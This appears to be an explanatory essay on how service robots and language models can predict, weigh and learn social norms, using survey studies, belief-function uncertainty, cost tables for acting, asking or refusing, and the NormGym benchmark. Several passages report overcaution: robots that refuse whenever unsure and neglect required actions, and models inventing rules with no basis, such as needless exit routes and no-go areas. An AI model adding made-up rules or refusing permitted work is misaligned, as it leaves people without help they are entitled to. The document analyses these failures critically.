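Researchers can ask about robots directly. *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 301 Americans and 435 Chinese people about a household robot in 15 scenarios where norms conflict. Participants rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one scenario, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the dish it is about to serve. Both groups most preferred that it discreetly tell only its owner, which is close to what the pharmacy robot should do. They disagreed sharply about the alternatives. Doing nothing,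 out of respect for table manners, averaged 4.21 in China and 1.66 in the United States. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously, so the two groups may have differed in how dangerous they thought the allergy was rather than in their norms.

In another scenario, a pipe bursts or a fire breaks out while the owner is in the bathroom. Americans preferred the robot to barge in (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking first), while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock (4.79 against 4.56). The samples differed in more than country, since the Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average and more often women. More importantly, nobody rated a human in the same situations, so an engineer can learn from the survey what people want from a household robot, but not whether an ordinary survey about people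 would have given her the same answers.

A direct comparison needs two groups of raters to judge the same act, one group when a person performs it and the other when a machine does. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) makes this comparison with two economic games. In the first, someone divides £10 between themselves and a stranger, who has no say. In the United Kingdom, 1,153 people rated all 11 possible splits in whole pounds. Half were told that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had left the choice to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

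An equal split was the most appropriate choice in both groups. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the model had made them, by at most about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was wider for selfish splits than for generous ones, though the equal split was also rated about 0.2 lower. Unfairness is unlikely to explain that drop, so participants presumably objected in part to leaving such a decision to a machine.

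In the second game, the stranger can reject an offer, in which case neither side gets anything. The 1,505 American raters found it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to do so. They found it more appropriate to reject an offer that came from a model, but mainly when the offer was generous, which is not what Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted.

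Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants contributed to a group in which one partner was sometimes labelled as an AI. Their expectations of what people ought to contribute were nearly identical with and without the label. However, participants saw only the group's combined contribution, so they could not judge the AI's behaviour separately. Two experiments with 492 people in *Whose agent are you?* suggest that the content of the norm can differ as well. Participants expected a human adviser to favour the person being advised, but expected an algorithm to recommend a more equal division, even when that person would get less.

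Robots sometimes get more leeway than people do. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) cites earlier work in which robots got away with disparaging or crass humour more easily than humans did. An engineer therefore can't adapt human norms to robots just by making every norm a little stricter.

Roles may matter more than individual acts. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years and rate what each side should do in seven relationships, including teacher and student, customer and seller, and close friends. In one condition both sides were human, and in the other one side was a superintelligent AI. People often resisted applying norms of care and romance to the AI. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship,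 even when the human was the student and the AI was the teacher. But no type of norm differed in all seven relationships, and every relationship had at least one type that did not differ. Even between romantic partners, people applied similar norms of exchange to humans and AI.

There are reasons to expect such differences. Earp, Lyreskog and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that AI systems lack conscious experience and don't get tired, which may affect how well they can fill a human role. A norm that entitles a pharmacist to a lunch break has no obvious purpose for a robot, but the norm against announcing a customer's medicine still has one, because the customer is just as embarrassed whoever says it. Norms that protect bystanders and customers seem likely to carry over to machines fairly well, while norms about the actor's own authority, feelings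 or needs seem likely to carry over badly. So the robot should keep its voice down as a pharmacist would, but shouldn't assume that customers will accept its order to stand back from the counter.

This is a guess, since none of these experiments covers everyday behaviour at a counter. A proper test would ask two groups to rate the same behaviours in the same settings, with a person as the actor for one group and a robot for the other. If the standard deviation between raters were 2 points, as in the American grid, the test would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference for one behaviour in one setting, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether people are stricter with robots overall would take far fewer people, because each person could rate many behaviours. The test would still miss norms that apply only to robots, such as rules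 on whether a machine may keep a recording of what customers tell it.

### Predicting an unjust norm

So far, a good prediction has meant one that matches what people expect, but people can expect unjust things. In much of the American South before the 1960s, an accurate survey of lunch counters would have recorded a norm that black customers must not sit down. The definition of a norm allows this because it requires that people demand a behavior and comply with it, but not that the behavior be just.

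Extending surveyed norms to a new setting can introduce an unjust norm where no one endorsed it. Suppose that in most of the surveyed workplaces, people consider it less appropriate for a woman to give orders than for a man. A robot in an unsurveyed pharmacy predicts the same norm there and responds more slowly to the female pharmacist, although nobody there has ever expected this. Staff who see its behaviour may conclude that their colleagues approve, and a norm that people privately dislike can survive for a long time if each believes the others support it. Asking participants to guess the most common answer, as Niszczota and Antoniou did, would record such a norm as genuine.

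A survey can also hide this kind of injustice. Most grids don't specify who is acting, so raters picture someone, and the average doesn't show whom. The Global Study included some contexts that specified details such as the actor's gender, but the published analysis leaves them for a later report. Averages can also hide a minority's objections. Ozbey and colleagues warn that models trained on combined ratings may hide meaningful disagreement. If 80% of customers don't mind a robot touching their arm to get their attention and 20% mind very much, the average rating may make the touch seem acceptable.

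Predicting what people expect does not justify doing it, just as a historian can describe the rules of a segregated lunch counter without approving of them. A norm's injustice is therefore no reason to predict it less accurately. Someone who wants to change the norm, or to protect people from it, needs to know where it holds.

But the reply justifies only predicting a rule. A robot that refuses to serve a customer enforces the rule, while a historian only describes it. The owner who sends the robot to the pharmacy must therefore also decide which of the predicted norms it should follow. This is easy for most norms, such as queueing or speaking quietly, because there is little wrong with following them. The owner would need a much stronger reason than a high rating to have the robot follow norms that treat people differently because of their sex, race or religion, and in many countries following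 them would be illegal. The owner can exclude such norms before the robot enters any setting, since this doesn't require knowing what the people there expect.

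## What can a robot do when it is unsure of the norm?

A robot may have answers from dozens of people about a library, but only predictions about a pharmacy counter, based on clinics, shops or a language model. If it stores both as plain rules, it will act on them with equal confidence, so it also needs to record how much evidence supports each norm. The variance from Gaussian-process regression can serve as this record for appropriateness ratings, but yes-or-no answers about whether something is forbidden need a different method.

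### Disagreement and ignorance

Sarathy and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory, an extension of probability theory named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. The robot divides one unit of support, called mass, into three parts: evidence that an action is forbidden, evidence that it isn't, and a remainder for what is unknown. The uncertainty interval for "forbidden" then has two bounds:

lower bound = mass for "forbidden"

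upper bound = 1 − mass for "not forbidden"

The width of the interval is the unknown mass. If a hundred people answer and half of them consider phone calls forbidden, the interval should be close to [0.5, 0.5]. If nobody has answered, it is [0, 1]. A single probability of 0.5 would describe both cases, but a few questions would help much only in the second.

The robot starts at [0, 1] and updates the interval with each new source, such as a visitor, a librarian or a sign on the wall. When every answer is a definite yes (1) or no (0), the update is

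new bound = (1 − w) × old bound + w × answer

where w is the weight of the new answer. The robot can give a librarian's answer more weight than a visitor's. If w is 0.2, a yes moves the interval to [0.2, 1], and a no after that moves it to [0.16, 0.8]. The width shrinks by a fifth each time, whether or not the answers agree.

A follow-up paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, shows how this can go wrong. Two simulated agents learned permissions from people's answers while moving from a library into a boardroom. The agent that always knew its location had an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library, which includes the 42% of people who had said that talking was permitted there. The other agent was unsure of its location near the boardroom door, so it counted the answers it received there towards both places. Because everyone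 had accepted talking in the boardroom, its interval for the library was [0.57, 0.78]. This interval is narrower because the agent had counted more answers, but it excludes the true figure of 42%. A robot that counted clinic answers as pharmacy answers would make the same mistake.

### Weakening borrowed evidence

In Shafer's remedy, called discounting, the robot multiplies the masses for and against by a number β between 0 and 1 and moves the rest to "unknown". *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting*, a 2023 paper on medical images, describes β as the degree of belief that the source is reliable. If the clinic survey gives strong evidence against saying the name of a patient's medicine aloud, and β is 0.5 for the pharmacy, the robot keeps half of the mass against and moves the other half to "unknown".

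| | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Unknown | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | [0.8, 0.9] |
| Pharmacy, discounted by half | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 | [0.4, 0.95] |

Discounting leaves the robot with less evidence, but that evidence still favours a ban by eight to one, so the robot is no more inclined to think the action is allowed.

The value of β should come from a test on held-out settings. If clinic norms hold in 75% of cases in settings about as similar to a clinic as the pharmacy is, and unrelated norms would match half the time by chance, then β is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The discount can also depend on the conclusion. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) describes methods for discounting a source that is more reliable about some answers than others. These methods would suit norms, since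 prohibitions seem to carry over to new settings better than permissions do.

Discounting matters even more when sources conflict. Suppose the evidence from shops is the reverse of the clinic's: 0.1 for "forbidden", 0.8 against it and 0.1 unknown. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine independent sources, multiplies their masses, drops the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Without discounting, the result is [0.49, 0.51], so the robot would be practically certain that opinion at the pharmacy is evenly split, although nobody there has said anything. If the robot first discounts both sources by half, the result is [0.32, 0.68]. Averaging the discounted masses instead gives [0.23, 0.78] and keeps the full 0.55 of unknown mass. Averaging seems safer when the sources may not be independent.

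### From an interval to an action

To choose an action, the robot needs to know how bad each mistake would be. *CATWAY* (2026) gives language models a table of costs for carrying out a person's instruction, asking a question first or refusing. These are its costs for clear, feasible instructions and for forbidden ones:

| | If permitted | If forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Do it | 0 | 20 |
| Ask first | 1 | 2 |
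| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the action is forbidden, the expected losses are 20p for acting, 1 + p for asking and 4(1 − p) for refusing. To minimize expected loss with these numbers, the robot should act if p is below about 5%, ask if p is between 5% and 60%, and refuse if p is higher.

On the clinic's evidence alone, p lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so the robot should refuse to say the medicine's name aloud. Discounting that evidence widens the interval to between 0.4 and 0.95. The loss from saying the name would still be at least 8, while the loss from asking would be at most 1.95, so the robot can rule out saying the name despite knowing little about pharmacies. It is less clear whether the robot should ask or refuse, because the interval includes 0.6, the boundary between those two choices.

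Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews several rules for such cases, and they disagree about the pharmacy. A robot that guards against the worst case should ask, since the loss from asking is at most 1.95 and the loss from refusing can reach 2.4. A robot that uses the midpoint of the interval, 0.675, should refuse, since the loss is then 1.3 for refusing and 1.7 for asking. A robot that minimises regret, the difference between the loss from its choice and the loss the best choice would have brought, should also refuse. Under the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the best and worst cases according to a "pessimism index", the robot should ask only if the index is above 0.73. Denœux finds such disagreements disturbing in general, but they matter little at the pharmacy because the losses from asking and refusing are close.

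The robot may also have a better option than any in the table, such as calling out only the customer's name and showing her the label when she reaches the counter. If the lost time counts as a loss of 0.5, this option has a lower expected loss than asking anywhere in the interval, and a lower expected loss than refusing unless p is above 88%. It is often easier to look for an action that is acceptable whichever norm applies than to find out which one does.

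The table also leaves out bad answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) assumes that a person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. Under the paper's penalties, a robot that is right 40% of the time on its own should ask (an expected penalty of 5.4, against 7.0 for acting), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0, against 4.8 for asking). If the penalty for asking rises from 1 to 6, the robot should ask only when its own accuracy is below 24%, instead of below 82%. A robot should therefore be less ready to interrupt a pharmacist when there is a long queue.

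People seem fairly willing to help a robot that shows what it is unsure about. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a street robot, passers-by stepped in to help 29 times. In 27 of these cases, they had looked through a peephole, read what the robot was unsure about and offered help accordingly. One participant objected that robots should be "very binary". But this robot was unsure about obstacles such as a puddle and a pile of leaves, and a customer may react less well to a robot that is unsure about her privacy.

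### When caution breaks a norm

A robot that refuses whenever it is unsure will break other norms, because settings also have norms that require action. Malle and colleagues note that prohibitions only rule actions out, while a single prescription is enough to determine what a robot should do. They conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions of any setting it enters, partly because people there will immediately expect it to follow them. In their proposed design, the robot is penalized for breaking a prohibition or neglecting a prescription but is not rewarded for compliance. If it were, it could accumulate unlimited reward for not doing forbidden things, even while standing still.

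*LUDIUS* (2026), a test for household robots, covers both acting when the robot should ask and failing to act when it should. The robot must ask before it throws something away, changes a device setting or touches anything private. But it must also let in a friend the residents are expecting, and sometimes step in unasked when somebody is about to make a mistake. It also fails if it asks a question and then does nothing further.

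The decision rule can handle this objection if the loss from refusing includes the required actions that the robot would neglect. Suppose the pharmacy requires staff to confirm the medicine with the customer before handing it over, and the label is too small for her to read. If the loss from refusing is now 15 instead of 4, asking is better in the worst case, at the midpoint and by the regret rule. If there is no chance to ask, the robot should speak up whenever p is below 43%, compared with 17% before. The numbers are invented, but leaving the loss from silence at zero would also mean choosing a number, and zero is a poor choice.

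Malle and colleagues suggest measuring all these costs in deontic force, the strength with which people demand something. Even "be efficient" becomes a norm, perhaps a mild prescription with a force of 0.3, which the robot weighs against politeness or privacy. This requires asking people how they balance speed against discretion, which few surveys do, but it lets the pharmacist discuss the balance without understanding an engineer's cost table.

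### Choosing what to ask

The owner can reduce the uncertainty with a quick survey at the pharmacy, and even a few local ratings can improve a prediction considerably. An obvious strategy is to ask about the actions with the widest intervals, since those answers reduce the robot's uncertainty most. But some of them would never change what the robot does. If V is the cost of a violation and H the cost of needlessly holding back, a correct answer saves the robot, on average, the smaller of two amounts:

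value of an answer = min(p × V, (1 − p) × H)

The costs in this table are invented, apart from those for naming a medicine, which are CATWAY's.

| Action | p | V | H | Value of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting a customer | 0.02 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Naming a medicine aloud | 0.675 | 20 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Telling people to stand back | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Whistling | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The robot is maximally unsure about whistling, but it has no need to whistle. It should instead ask first about telling people to stand back. For a single customer, an answer about naming medicines is worth 1.3, less than the average penalty of 1.7 for asking. If the same answer will apply to the next hundred customers, it is worth 130. This is a good reason to ask such questions before the pharmacy opens, rather than when a customer is waiting.

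Broad questions can be more useful than narrow ones. Asking whether strangers may overhear anything about what a customer is collecting would cover the medicine, the dose and the illness. The answers also help the robot set the discount. If people at the pharmacy confirm nine of ten norms borrowed from the clinic, the robot can trust its other borrowed norms more, though not fully, because the true rate of agreement could still be between 56% and nearly 100%.

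### Practising with a teacher

A survey covers only the actions its designers thought of, but a robot may plan others. Malle and colleagues therefore propose a Norm Learning Game, in which the robot says what it intends to do and people from the community correct it. The robot begins with a Starting Norm Base, which links settings to actions and gives each link a deontic force. Actions not linked to a setting are treated as irrelevant there. Borrowed norms could supply the missing links for an unsurveyed setting, but they should keep their wide intervals.

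The simplest version takes place entirely in text. A teacher tells a nursing robot that it is at the front desk and has to deliver Ms Jones's medication to her room. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher can point out a missing norm, such as getting the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication. The teacher can also correct the robot's priorities if it plans to enter the room before announcing itself, or tell it that it has mistaken one setting for another. Later versions would use virtual reality.

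The game is especially useful for learning prohibitions. These are hard to learn by watching, because people in a well-behaved community rarely break them, and hard to learn from teachers, who are more likely to mention what one should do than what one must not. At the pharmacy, with no customers present, the robot could propose calling out "Ms Jones, your antibiotics are ready". This would prompt a correction that the pharmacist might never have thought to offer, without embarrassing anyone.

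Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the idea in 2020, but later work suggests that people readily teach robots this way. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated healthcare robot, and 89.5% of them both gave it instructions and evaluated its proposals. Participants adapted their method to the task's difficulty and the robot's progress. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* combines both kinds of teaching in one algorithm. The choice of teachers remains a problem, because if only pharmacists play the game, the robot will learn what staff consider discreet enough, and customers may disagree.

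### Learning by watching

Some norms will come up only after the robot has started work, and it has to learn those from how people behave and react. *NormGym* tests whether language models can do this. A newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. The other characters follow a hidden norm. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see for one turn. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

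The 50 possible norms are all arbitrary. Twelve restrict access to places, for example by banning one door. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, and eleven allocate shared resources, such as seats reserved for characters with a certain shirt colour. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and revise a written guess about the norm. The guess then stays fixed while the newcomer runs six new errands for each norm, three in the café and three in another layout, such as a library, hospital or pharmacy. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by luck.

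The scores below are the percentages of episodes in which the newcomer completed its whole errand without a violation.

| | Café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best small open model | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0 | 88.0 |

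Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of its goals, so the errands weren't the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to work out the norm. This is a strong argument for telling a robot the norms of a new place whenever possible. The human figures show that the tasks are possible, but they cover only 25 of the norms and use the best performance on each, so a typical person would score lower.

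Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in the new layouts as in the café, succeeding in 77 episodes out of 150 compared with 83. That is encouraging for a robot that moves between pharmacies with the same rules. But the researchers kept the norm the same in both places, so the result isn't evidence about transfer between settings with different norms.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their guesses improved less after they saw somebody else penalized, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that characters must keep more than six squares away from anyone in another group. It then saw 173 unpenalized moves that broke this supposed rule, but dropped it only after being penalized itself. People, by contrast, said they relied mainly on what they saw others do, or on both that and their own mistakes. The stronger models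 made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, but they kept breaking the norm and being penalized after that. Further training raised a small model's score from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

The models also invented norms. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. A robot that followed such rules would be needlessly cautious, and its detours might confuse customers.

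Copying other people's habits is a related risk. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a model into a group that discussed exam questions and refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke a hidden rule, such as a requirement to include a certain symbol. Individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. The models that followed the rule best tended to copy more of these habits too, even when a habit interfered with the task, such as opening with a sonnet under a 200-word limit. The strongest model's accuracy and compliance then both fell by more than half. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check in *NormGym*. After the other characters adopted an irrelevant habit, it kept a perfect score on six of eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

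Real pharmacies are harder than the simulation in some ways. The simulated norms never change, and every violation gets an immediate and unmistakable response. If strangers let 60% of real violations pass without a reaction, as Rai and colleagues' survey suggests, a robot would have to offend five customers to have a 92% chance of provoking at least one reaction, and it might not recognise an embarrassed look as a reaction. A robot that learns mainly from its own violations is therefore badly suited to a place where people often don't react to them. Pharmacies are easier in another way, because most of their norms have a purpose that a language model can work out in advance.

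Newer models may well do better. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which is more recent than those in the test, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a player has to discover hidden rules by trial and error. Scores for it on NormGym are hard to find. ARC-AGI-3 has no other characters to watch and no social penalties, so even a near-perfect score doesn't show whether the model can learn a norm from other people's behaviour without first breaking it.
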